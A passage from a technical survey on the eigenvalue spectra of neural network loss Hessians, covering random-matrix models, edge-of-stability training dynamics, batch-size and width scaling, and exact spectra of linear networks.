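Spacings alone don't determine the outliers, but the theory behind them suggests an assumption that does. In many random matrices with GOE spacings, the eigenvectors are also spread evenly over all directions. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, use this to model the Hessian of a batch of $b$ samples:

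$$H=s(b)\,X+A$$

Here $A$ is the true Hessian, averaged over all possible data. It has a fixed number of outliers $\theta_j$, and most of its other eigenvalues are zero. The matrix $X$ is the noise from using a finite batch, and the factor $s(b)$ shrinks as the batch grows. $X$ may have almost any spectral density, but its eigenvectors must be spread out in the sense of quantum unique ergodicity, which means that their components along any fixed direction look like independent Gaussians.

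The spectrum of $H$ then follows from free addition. Let $g_A(z)$ be the average of $1/(z-\lambda)$ over the bulk eigenvalues of $A$. An outlier $\theta$ of the true Hessian appears in the batch Hessian at

$$\lambda=\theta+R_{sX}\big(g_A(\theta)\big)\;\approx\;\theta+s\,m+s^2v\left(\frac1\theta+\frac{\varepsilon a}{\theta^2}\right)$$

if this lies outside the bulk. The noise eigenvalues have mean $m$ and variance $v$, and a small share $\varepsilon$ of the bulk eigenvalues of $A$ is nonzero, with mean $a$. With $m=\varepsilon=0$ this reduces to the familiar outlier formula for a semicircle. Suppose $\theta=2$, the noise variance $s^2v$ is 1 for a batch of 100, and $s$ falls like $1/\sqrt b$. The outlier appears at 2.5 for a batch of 100 and at 2.125 for a batch of 400, so small batches exaggerate the sharpness.

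Baskerville and colleagues tested the formula by measuring the five largest eigenvalues on ten random batches at each of many batch sizes. At every checkpoint they fitted the five values $\theta_j$, three shared constants and the exponent of a power law for $s(b)$. Before training, the formula fitted all three networks very well. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, the fit was worse in the middle of training and good again at the end. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, it was reasonable until about epoch 225 but had failed almost completely by epoch 300. For a fully connected network on MNIST, it was poor after a single epoch.

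They regard the good fits as indirect evidence of random-matrix statistics in large networks, and suggest that the formula works best for networks with smoother loss surfaces. The MNIST result weakens this argument, because the direct test found GOE spacings in small fully connected networks on MNIST both before and after training. The spacings can apparently match GOE even where the outlier formula fails. The best exponent also generally differed from the $\frac12$ that averaging independent samples would give, so even the successful fits do not confirm the simplest version of the model. The assumption of a fixed number of outliers also does not suit language models, where Meterez and colleagues found thousands.

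### Damping in adaptive optimizers

Methods that adapt their steps to the curvature update the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,(\hat H+\delta I)^{-1}\nabla L$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\hat H$ is an estimate of the curvature with no negative eigenvalues. The damping constant $\delta$ is usually just a safeguard against dividing by numbers close to zero. Baskerville and colleagues propose a second role for it. The estimate $\hat H$ comes from noisy data, often the same data as the gradient, so its errors and those of the gradient can combine into a bias. But the damped inverse is the matrix version of a Stieltjes transform at the point $-\delta$. For many random matrices, results called local laws prove that its effect on any fixed direction is nearly deterministic, with an error of order $1/(N\delta)$ for $N$ parameters.

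If such a law holds for $\hat H$, a fixed matrix can replace the random inverse as long as

$$\delta\gg\frac{\alpha\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert}{N}$$

The gradient noise is then the only randomness left in the step, so noise that averages to zero in the gradient also averages to zero in the step. This simplification fails without damping. Adam uses a diagonal matrix instead, for which the proven error shrinks only like $N^{-2/3}$. With ten million parameters, this is about 0.00002, compared with 0.0000001 for $1/N$.

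This proposal remains theoretical. The paper trains no network to test it, and Baskerville and colleagues think a local law cannot yet be proved for the Hessian of any deep network. An earlier paper, *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning* (Granziol and Baskerville, 2020), did test damping, which it treats as shrinkage, meaning that a noisy matrix estimate is corrected by mixing it with a multiple of the identity. In its experiments, more damping helped large networks train and raised their test performance above that of stochastic gradient descent. These experiments do not test local laws, because the benefit of damping does not depend on them.

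### Larger networks

No one appears to have repeated the direct test on the Hessian of a larger network. Baskerville's thesis, *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), leaves this to future research, and Keating still cited only the original experiments in November 2024. The closest substitute is Thamm and colleagues' test of weight matrices from AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, trained on ImageNet. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, did not reject the Wigner surmise for any layer they examined. This result may not carry over to Hessians, because the entries of a weight matrix start out independent.

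Numerical precision is part of the obstacle. If the 15.3 million eigenvalues of VGG-16's Hessian were spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the average gap would be about $7\times10^{-8}$, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit numbers. Most of the real gaps are much smaller, because most of the eigenvalues crowd around zero. One way around this is to study the Gauss-Newton matrix instead and compute its eigenvalues from the smaller kernel matrix, as Bauer and colleagues did for the Fisher matrix. This would give enough eigenvalues for a spacing test, without the zeros forced by the limited rank.

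## Experiments that vary step size, batch size and width

A spectrum calculated for random weights predicts some things about early training. The step-size limit of Karakida, Akaho and Amari identified runs that diverged within the first hundred steps, and Pennington and colleagues showed experimentally that the initial Jacobian spectrum affects how soon a very deep network starts to learn. Testing whether such a spectrum also predicts later training requires experiments that change one factor at a time and track the Hessian as the network learns.

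### Sharpness rises to the limit set by the step size

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. Their main example was a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared loss and a small step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost all of training, an effect they named progressive sharpening.

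At a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/0.01 = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The run would have diverged on a quadratic, but here the loss kept falling, unevenly, and the sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of training.

They saw the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, a transformer trained on the text dataset WikiText-2, and deep linear networks. Three further tests tie it to the step size:

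- When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only when the run was back at the edge.
- With momentum, it levelled off at the higher limit $2(1+\mu)/\eta$.
- When they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, gradient descent behaved almost as before if the run had not yet reached the edge, and diverged quickly if it had.

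The initial sharpness can be a very poor guide to the sharpness later in training. In a VGG network with batch normalization, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when Cohen and colleagues followed the gradient in steps small enough to avoid all instability. Keeping the sharpness below the stability limit, which is 2 divided by the step size, for the whole run would take a step size under 0.0009 and about 16,600 steps. The network trained in 329 steps at a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5. So the sharpness the network reaches depends mostly on the step size.

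### Oscillations that lower the sharpness

The two-parameter network $f=aw$, trained to output 1, shows why the run doesn't diverge. Its error is $r=aw-1$, and one step of gradient descent multiplies $a^2-w^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2r^2$. The sign of the error makes no difference, so every swing to either side brings $a$ and $w$ closer together in size. At a perfect fit the sharpness is

$$a^2+w^2=\sqrt{(a^2-w^2)^2+4}$$

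and it therefore falls as the two weights even out. Take a step size of 0.5, for which the limit is 4, and start at $a=2$, $w=0.55$. The perfect fit with the same $a^2-w^2$ has a sharpness of 4.20, so it is unstable. The error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.10 to 0.20 over eleven steps. By then $a^2-w^2$ has shrunk enough for the oscillation to die out, and the weights settle at a fit with a sharpness of about 3.76.

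Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this happens for general loss functions. Let $S(\theta)$ be the sharpness, $u$ its eigenvector, and $x$ the displacement of the weights along $u$. The gradient at the displaced point is

$$\nabla L(\theta+xu)\approx\nabla L(\theta)+xS\,u+\tfrac12x^2\,\nabla S(\theta)$$

A quadratic loss has only the first two terms. The third contains $x^2$, so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley, and a step against it always lowers the sharpness. Write $y$ for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Then

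$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\Big(\alpha-\frac{\beta}{2}x_t^2\Big)$$

with $\alpha=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$, the rate of progressive sharpening, and $\beta=\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once it passes the limit, $x$ grows exponentially until $\frac\beta2x^2$ exceeds $\alpha$. The sharpness then falls below the limit, $x$ shrinks, and the cycle starts again. The two forces balance at $y=0$ and $x^2=2\alpha/\beta$.

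Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ contain the gradient of the sharpness, which comes from third derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's spectrum at one point therefore does not determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$, whether we measure the spectrum or calculate it for infinite width. If the Hessian were constant, both would be zero and the sharpness would not change.

Damian and colleagues tested a refined version of these equations on a fully connected network and a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a small transformer that classified sentences by sentiment. The predicted loss and sharpness closely tracked the actual values, though some runs, especially with logistic loss, needed a generalized form of the equations. The theory covers only the case of one unstable eigenvalue, and its proof holds for a limited number of steps.

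### Central flows

In practice several eigenvalues usually reach the limit, and the oscillations then interact and can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following each oscillation by averaging over them. The average of $x$ is zero but the average of $x^2$ is some $\sigma^2$, so with one unstable eigenvalue the averaged weights follow

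$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\Big],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot(-\nabla L)}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}$$

They choose $\sigma^2$ so that the sharpness stays at exactly $2/\eta$, as it does in experiments. This gives $\sigma^2 = 2\alpha/\beta$, the balance point of the previous equations. Substituting this value removes the gradient's component along $\nabla S$, so the weights move along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. With several unstable eigenvalues, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ replaces $\sigma^2$, and the penalty becomes $\frac12\nabla_w\operatorname{tr}[H(w)\Sigma]$. Three conditions determine $\Sigma$: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above $2/\eta$, the oscillations must lie along the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues equal $2/\eta$, and $\Sigma$ must have no negative eigenvalues.

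In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01, one eigenvalue reached 200 at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while ordinary gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) drifted away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the average training loss, which exceeds the loss at the averaged weights by $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma/\eta$.

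The derivation is heuristic, and the flow covers only full-batch training. The flow becomes less accurate at large step sizes and when the loss spikes, which happens more often with cross-entropy. But it predicts the path of a real network's weights over thousands of steps, which no calculation from the initial spectrum has done.

The central flow doesn't explain progressive sharpening, and according to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, neither does earlier work. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) gives a partial explanation. Fitting all the training points forces the network's input-output Jacobian to grow, which usually makes the Hessian grow too. But a kernel model's Hessian doesn't change when the Jacobian grows, so kernel models should not sharpen at all, and very wide networks should sharpen little.

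### Where wide networks become lazy

Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained tanh networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, from five random starts each. They followed the gradient flow so that the step size could not affect the results. Under the lazy scaling, which neural tangent kernel theory uses, the peak sharpness fell as the width grew, and so did its ratio to the initial sharpness, consistent with the limit of 1 that the theory predicts. Networks with standard initialization also sharpened less when they were wider, but the trend was unclear between 512 and 1,024 units. Networks sharpened more when they were deeper or trained on more data.

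*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022) reports that networks 1,000 to 8,000 units wide can still reach the edge of stability while their weights stay near their initial values. This is less surprising if the step size already puts the stability limit close to the initial sharpness, because the sharpness then needs to rise only slightly to reach it.

Under μP, the scaling that preserves feature learning, the rise does not fade with width. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, explain the difference with a two-layer linear network. With a single input equal to 1 and a target $y$, their equations simplify a great deal. Let the output be $f=\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt m}\sum_i a_iw_i$, let the learning rate be $\eta\gamma^2$, and let $k$ be the mean of $a_i^2+w_i^2$ over the $m$ hidden units, which here is the neural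 tangent kernel multiplied by $\gamma^2$. One step changes the output and the kernel to

$$f'=f-\eta k r+\frac{\gamma^2}{m}\,\eta^2r^2f,\qquad k'=k+\frac{\gamma^2}{m}\big(\eta^2r^2k-4\eta rf\big),\qquad r=f-y$$

The width $m$ enters the update only through $\gamma^2/m$. Under the lazy scaling, $\gamma=1$, so a network with 1,000 hidden units changes its kernel one-thousandth as much per step as a network with one unit and the same $f$ and $k$. Under μP, $\gamma^2=m$, so the width drops out of the update and matters only through the random starting values, where its effect shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. At a perfect fit, $k$ is also the sharpness, scaled to match the learning rate.

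In one set of experiments, a two-layer convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs with cross-entropy loss and a batch size of 128. Under μP, the sharpness curves for different widths nearly coincided and levelled off near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Under the lazy scaling, wider networks had lower sharpness. The best step size stayed the same across widths under μP but shifted under the lazy scaling.

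Some quantities still depended on width under μP. In a three-layer convolutional network, the training loss and the largest kernel eigenvalue drifted away from their values at a width of 4,096 channels. The gap in the kernel eigenvalue grew as the square of training time. Only the largest Hessian eigenvalues stayed close across widths. A likely reason is the stabilizing feedback, which pulls the sharpness to $2/\eta$ at any width, removing differences that would otherwise build up. If so, matching sharpness curves result partly from the common step size and are weaker evidence that the networks are similar.

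A learning rate can carry over between networks of different sizes even if training does not reach the edge of stability. Noci and colleagues varied the depth of residual networks with one layer per block, suitably scaling down each block's contribution. The sharpness curves nearly matched and the best learning rate carried over, even though the sharpness of deeper networks settled below $2/\eta$. With two layers per block, as in transformers, the curves differed and the learning rate no longer carried over. They obtained similar results when they varied the width of GPT-2, a small language model. The more recent theory of Lauditi and colleagues predicts the same contrast between the two scalings in deep linear networks.

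### Why small batches need small steps

Training usually computes each gradient on a small random batch. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (Granziol, Zohren and Roberts, 2020) starts from the idea that batch noise pushes the Hessian's outliers outward, as does the later model of Baskerville and colleagues. This shift is proportional to $1/B$, where $B$ is the batch size, as long as the outlier lies well outside the noise spectrum.

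We can derive such a result for the Gauss-Newton matrix with one output and squared loss. Suppose the output gradient of each sample is a shared vector of squared length $\lambda$ plus noise of squared length $s$, and that there are so many parameters that all these vectors are nearly perpendicular. The Gauss-Newton matrix of a batch has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a $B\times B$ matrix with $(\lambda+s)/B$ on the diagonal and $\lambda/B$ elsewhere. The largest is $\lambda+s/B$, and the step size must satisfy

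$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda+s/B}$$

With $\lambda=10$ and $s=10{,}000$, the step-size limit is 0.018 for a batch of 100 and 0.033 for a batch of 200, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the limit. It reaches 0.18 for a batch of 10,000 and never exceeds 0.2. Granziol and colleagues derive this pattern for stochastic gradient descent under much weaker assumptions, with the best step size growing in proportion to the batch size up to a threshold and then leveling off. The range of batch sizes over which growth is linear depends on the kind of noise. With semicircle noise, the fluctuations can at most double an outlier before it merges into the bulk, and below the batch size where that happens, the limit grows only like $\sqrt B$.

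For Adam with its usual small damping, the predicted step size grows like the square root of the batch size $B$. A rough argument gives the same scaling. The gradient size that Adam divides by shrinks like $1/\sqrt B$ when noise dominates. Dividing a curvature of order $1/B$ by this leaves $1/\sqrt B$, and the allowed step size is inversely proportional to that curvature. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 should then allow a step size four times as large for stochastic gradient descent but only twice as large for Adam.

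To test the rules, they found the largest learning rate at which a VGG-16 network could train on CIFAR-100 without diverging at a batch size of 128, then scaled it to other batch sizes. The network failed to train under rules that gave larger steps than theirs, and rules that gave smaller steps led to worse validation error. They also report tests on wide residual networks and ImageNet.

The argument takes the full Hessian as given, but the batch size also affects which Hessian training reaches. In the 2021 experiments, the full-dataset sharpness rose to $2/\eta$ only for large batches. It stayed lower for smaller batches, and with 8 images per step and cross-entropy loss it fell through most of training. The simple model above can accommodate this dependence on batch size if training drives the sharpness of the typical *batch* to $2/\eta$. The full-dataset sharpness then settles near $2/\eta-s/B$,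 which is lower for small batches.

Researchers now track a quantity of this kind, the batch sharpness:

$$\mathbb E_B\!\left[\frac{g_B^\top H_B\,g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\right]$$

Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that batch sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient, hovers around $2/\eta$ in image classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent with step size $\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) tracks both batch and full-batch sharpness for batches of 100, 500 and 2,000 images and focuses on explaining the gap between them. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also warns that full-batch sharpness alone can be misleading.

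### Language models in 2026

The largest test so far, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of GPT-style models with 43 to 787 million parameters. Nearly all the models trained on web text with AdamW, a variant of Adam.

With random batches, comparing $\eta$ with $2/\lambda_{\max}$ is no longer enough. Suppose a single direction has curvature $a$ on average, with variance $v$ between batches. The mean squared error along it shrinks only if $(1-\eta a)^2+\eta^2v<1$, or

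$$\eta<\frac{2}{a+v/a}$$

The noise lowers the limit according to the same formula that gives the position of an outlier under semicircle noise. Cai and colleagues therefore measure the critical step size directly. At each checkpoint they replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation, simulate the optimizer on it at a range of step sizes, and find the smallest one at which the weights diverge. If that step size is close to the one used in training, the run is at the edge of stability.

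Negative curvature complicates the test because it makes the quadratic diverge at every step size. They found negative eigenvalues throughout, but after the initial warm-up these were at most a tenth the size of the largest positive eigenvalue, so they added just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative curvature. Meterez and colleagues measured much larger negative eigenvalues, possibly because of a difference in how many units almost never activate.

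Most checkpoints were at the edge. In one example, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size and diverged at 1.2 times. There were three exceptions:

- **Small batches.** In the smallest model, runs with 512 or 1,024 sequences per step spent much of training at the edge, and runs with 256 spent less. Across five datasets, the batch size at which the edge appears rises with the largest batch size that still gives nearly the best final loss.
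- **Step-size decay.** After a large enough cut in the step size, the critical value stayed well above it for the rest of the run.
- **Steps that are too large.** At a peak step size of 0.04, the critical value was only about a tenth of the actual one, and the final loss was worse.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) computed the true sharpness at checkpoints of Pythia-14M and found that an estimate based on perturbing the weights, which takes little compute, follows it closely. This supports using the estimate for larger models, where computing the true value is infeasible. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) trained a small attention model on artificial sequences and found the sharpness above $2/\eta$, with several unstable directions that kept rotating. The loss still stayed bounded, so oscillation along one direction in a fixed valley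 is too simple a description of this model's training.

Other optimizers may need a different definition of sharpness. Muon adjusts whole weight matrices at once, and *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) replaces the largest eigenvalue with the result of a search over possible matrix steps, which is not guaranteed to find the maximum.

### Does learning happen along the top eigenvectors?

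In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that the gradient in the classifiers they trained soon came to lie mostly in the space spanned by the top Hessian eigenvectors, one for each class. This space changed little over long periods of training, and they suggested that learning may happen mostly within it. If so, a theory of these outlier directions would be nearly enough to explain training.

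Song, Ahn and Yun tested this in 2024 by changing the training steps. According to *BSFA* (2025), the training loss stopped falling when they projected each update onto the top eigenvectors, but it kept falling when they removed that part of the update instead. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) repeated the test with a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. It found the same pattern, and steps without the top eigenvectors lowered the loss just as ordinary training did.

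A quadratic loss in two dimensions shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the curvatures are 200 and 0.1, and the weights are 0.01 from the minimum in the first direction and 1 from it in the second. The gradient components are then 2 and 0.1, so 99.75% of the gradient's squared length lies along the steep direction. But that direction accounts for only 0.01 of the total loss of 0.06. At a step size of 0.01, each step moves the weights to the opposite side of the minimum in the steep direction, at the same distance, so the loss from that direction doesn't change. The entire decrease in loss comes from the small gradient component along the flat direction. In a real network at the edge of stability, most of the gradient likewise goes into oscillations that cancel over time.

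The top eigenvectors still matter for stability. In *BSFA*, training speed hardly changed when the part of each step along them was rescaled, but it changed markedly when the rest of the step was. Networks trained from the start without movement along the top eigenvectors often matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary training, but many of them diverged at larger step sizes. This is expected from the self-stabilizing mechanism, because oscillation along the direction of highest curvature lowers the sharpness, and these networks cannot oscillate that way. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2019, when removing movement along the top eigenvector made the sharpness rise further than usual.

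These experiments used small networks. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses "bulk" for part of a different matrix, the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. That bulk need not overlap with the flat directions of the Hessian, so the paper's finding that training restricted to the bulk makes no progress does not necessarily contradict these experiments.

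## Exact spectra at finite size, from symmetry and linear networks

The theories so far assume random weights, a large width, or both. For some networks, we can write down the Hessian's eigenvalues exactly at any size, even after training. The simplest are linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function.

### Zero eigenvalues that more data cannot remove

Take a linear network $f(x)=VWx$ with $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden units and $K$ outputs. For any invertible $m\times m$ matrix $G$, replacing $W$ with $GW$ and $V$ with $VG^{-1}$ leaves the function unchanged. If $G=I+\varepsilon A$ with a small $\varepsilon$, the weights move in the direction

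$$(\delta W,\delta V)=(AW,\,-VA)$$

If the gradient of the loss is zero at the starting point, it is still zero after the replacement, because the replacement takes critical points to critical points. The Hessian measures how the gradient changes, so it maps the direction of this move to zero.

The matrix $A$ has $m^2$ entries. If the hidden layer is no wider than the input or the output, and both weight matrices have full rank, every $A$ gives a different direction, so the Hessian has at least $m^2$ zero eigenvalues. When the input and output also have width $m$, as in the linear network of Pennington and Worah, at least half of the Hessian's $2m^2$ eigenvalues are zero.

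The Gauss-Newton matrix allows a more general count. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the matrix $VW$. Let $q$ be the smallest of $d$, $m$ and $K$. For inputs that span all $d$ dimensions and weights of full rank,

$$\operatorname{rank}G=q(d+K-q)$$

Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) factorized the Gauss-Newton matrix of a deep linear network in *Analytic insights into structure and rank of neural network hessian maps*, and this count follows from their factorization at any depth.

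The residual matrix has low rank too. With two layers of weights, a second derivative is nonzero only between an entry of $V$ and an entry of $W$ that share a hidden unit. The matrix therefore has rank $2ms$, where $s$ is the rank of the $K\times d$ matrix $\frac1N\sum_n r_nx_n^\top$. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 10,100 weights. Its Gauss-Newton matrix has rank at most 100 and its residual matrix has rank at most 200, so at least 9,800 eigenvalues of the Hessian are zero for any weights and any number of samples. Pennington and Bahri's model has no zero eigenvalues of this kind when samples far outnumber parameters, because it treats the entries of the Jacobian as independent.

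### A complete spectrum for one input and one output

For a linear network with one input and one output, Singh and Hofmann, in *Closed form of the Hessian Spectrum for some Neural Networks*, give every eigenvalue at every point. The function is $f(x)=(a\cdot w)\,x$, where $a$ and $w$ are vectors of $m$ weights. Let $s$ now be the mean squared input and $e=\frac1N\sum_nx_nr_n$ the average product of input and error. The Hessian is then

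$$H=s\,uu^\top+e\begin{pmatrix}0&I\\I&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{pmatrix}w\\a\end{pmatrix}$$

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has rank one. The second is the residual matrix, which has $m$ eigenvalues at $e$ and $m$ at $-e$. Adding a matrix of rank one can pull at most one eigenvalue out of each of these groups, so $m-1$ stay at $e$ and $m-1$ at $-e$. The other two follow from the traces of $H$ and $H^2$:

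$$\lambda_\pm=\tfrac12\Big(T\pm\sqrt{T^2+4e\,(e+2s\,a\cdot w)}\Big),\qquad T=s\big(\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert w\rVert^2\big)$$

Suppose there are 100 hidden units, the mean squared input and the target slope are both 1, and $a$ and $w$ have length 1 with $a\cdot w=0.5$. Then $e=-0.5$, and the Hessian has 99 eigenvalues at 0.5, 99 at −0.5, one at 1.87 and one at 0.13. If training then aligns $a$ and $w$ so that the slope is 1, the fit is perfect, and the Hessian has one eigenvalue at 2 and 199 at zero.

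The spectrum depends on the data only through two averages, so the number of samples doesn't matter if those averages stay the same. It differs from the spectrum of a free sum of a Wishart and a Wigner matrix because every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the same vector $u$. With ReLU units, the Hessian splits into two blocks, one for the units that respond to positive inputs and one for those that respond to negative inputs. Singh and Hofmann find that each block behaves like a linear network.

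### Deep linear networks after training

With $L$ layers of weights, the spectrum becomes simple if the layers are balanced, which means that neighbouring layers have the same nonzero singular values $\sigma_i$ and their singular vectors line up. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps a linear network balanced if it starts that way. Suppose also that the inputs are uncorrelated, with variance 1. A change to layer $l$ reaches output direction $i$ through the later layers, and the signal from input direction $j$ reaches it through the earlier ones. At a perfect fit, the eigenvalues are therefore

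$$\lambda_{ij}=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sigma_i^{2(L-l)}\,\sigma_j^{2(l-1)}$$

with one eigenvalue for each pair of an output and an input direction. Directions that the network doesn't use have $\sigma=0$. The first layer has no earlier layers, so its term contains no factor $\sigma_j$ and survives even when the network ignores input direction $j$.

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, study the case where the target matrix has $r$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest are zero. Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pair of one input direction and one output direction. If the network uses both directions, all $L$ layers contribute and the eigenvalue is $L$. If it uses only one, a single layer contributes and the eigenvalue is 1. With $d$ inputs and $K$ outputs, there are $r^2$ eigenvalues equal to $L$ and $r(d+K-2r)$ equal to 1, and the rest are zero. In their simulation with 10 inputs,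 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 units, $r=4$ and three layers, the spectrum had a group of 16 eigenvalues about 3 times as large as those in a second group of 72. When they put a tanh after each layer and varied the depth from 2 to 7, the ratio still followed $L$.

They prove that gradient descent reaches this spectrum if the initial weights are balanced and line up with the target. Their error bound shrinks exponentially with time only if the unused singular values start at zero. Otherwise, under the paper's update rule, these values decay only as a power of training time, and more slowly in deeper networks.

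Deng and colleagues conclude from this result that a gap between large and small eigenvalues does not require unbalanced data. The inputs in their example are balanced, but the target is not, since it uses only 4 of the 10 input directions. If there are as many inputs as outputs and the target uses every input direction, then $r=d=K$, the lower group is empty, and every nonzero eigenvalue equals $L$. The target and the numbers of inputs and outputs therefore determine whether there is a gap, and depth determines its size.

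Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the same formula for arbitrary singular values and connect it to the labels. If each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and the network fits these labels exactly, then $\sigma_i^2=\alpha_i^{1/L}$, where $\alpha_i$ is the share of samples in class $i$. The sharpness is

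$$\lambda_{\max}=L\,\alpha_{\max}^{\,1-1/L}$$

Take three inputs, two hidden layers of three units, and two classes. The network has 24 weights, and the Gauss-Newton matrix has rank $2\times(3+2-2)=6$. The formula gives all six nonzero eigenvalues:

| Output direction | Input direction | Classes of equal size | Classes with 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger class | Larger class | 1.890 | 2.585 |
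| Smaller class | Smaller class | 1.890 | 1.026 |
| One class | The other class | 1.890 (twice) | 1.747 (twice) |
| Larger class | Unused | 0.630 | 0.862 |
| Smaller class | Unused | 0.630 | 0.342 |

With equal classes, the nonzero eigenvalues form two groups whose ratio is exactly the depth, as in *Depth, Not Data*. Unequal classes split both groups and raise the sharpness by more than a third. The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. The example also contradicts the claim by Singh and colleagues that the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most the square of the smallest width. That bound would be four here, which is too low because their count leaves out the pairs with an unused direction.

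They tested the assumptions on image datasets by dropping them one at a time. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the predictions became more accurate as training progressed. The predicted link between sharpness and the size of the largest class also held under a standard unbalanced initialization, and held approximately with tanh units. It failed on raw images, where sharpness did not vary consistently with the largest class's share.

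Raw images also weaken the effect of depth. For arbitrary inputs, Singh and colleagues prove only that the sharpness of a balanced network lies between a lower bound, which comes from the first layer alone, and $L$ times that bound. For least-squares solutions on the original image datasets, the sharpness was close to the lower bound, so the factor $L$ in the top eigenvalue mostly disappeared. The sharpness was close to the upper bound only after they made the input variances equal.

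Their formula also predicts that sharpness doesn't depend on the number of samples, but Cohen and colleagues had found that networks sharpen more when they train on more data. The formula describes balanced solutions, and training may reach unbalanced ones.

### Symmetries that force eigenvalues to coincide

In the balanced example, many eigenvalues are exactly equal because the classes are interchangeable. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*, proposes that the spectra of nonlinear networks have a similar origin. In his account, large groups of eigenvalues coincide in a more symmetric setting near the actual one. The actual setting breaks the symmetry, and the groups spread into the observed clusters and outliers.

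Symmetry can force eigenvalues of the Hessian $H$ to coincide. Let $g$ be a rotation, reflection or permutation of the parameters that leaves $H$ unchanged, so that $Hg=gH$. If $Hv=\lambda v$, then $H(gv)=g(Hv)=\lambda(gv)$, so $gv$ is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. If such symmetries map $v$ to $k$ linearly independent vectors, then $\lambda$ has multiplicity at least $k$.

The weights don't have to be symmetric. Arjevani gives the example of the sum of the products $v_iv_j$ over all pairs $i<j$. Its Hessian has 0 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, so with ten coordinates one eigenvalue is 9 and the other nine are −1. This holds at every point, including points where no two coordinates are equal.

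For a neural network, he combines symmetries from two sources. Suppose the data come from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Swapping the two input coordinates doesn't change this distribution. Suppose also that the solution's output depends only on $x_1+x_2$. A change $\delta W_1$ to the first layer enters the derivative of the output as $\delta W_1x$, which stays the same if we swap both the coordinates of $x$ and the columns of $\delta W_1$. After averaging over the data, $\delta W_1$ and its column-swapped version therefore have the same curvature.

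He applies this at solutions that make the best possible predictions for the whole distribution, not just for a training sample. At these solutions the average output error is zero for every input, so the residual matrix is zero and the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix.

### From the symmetric reference to clusters and outliers

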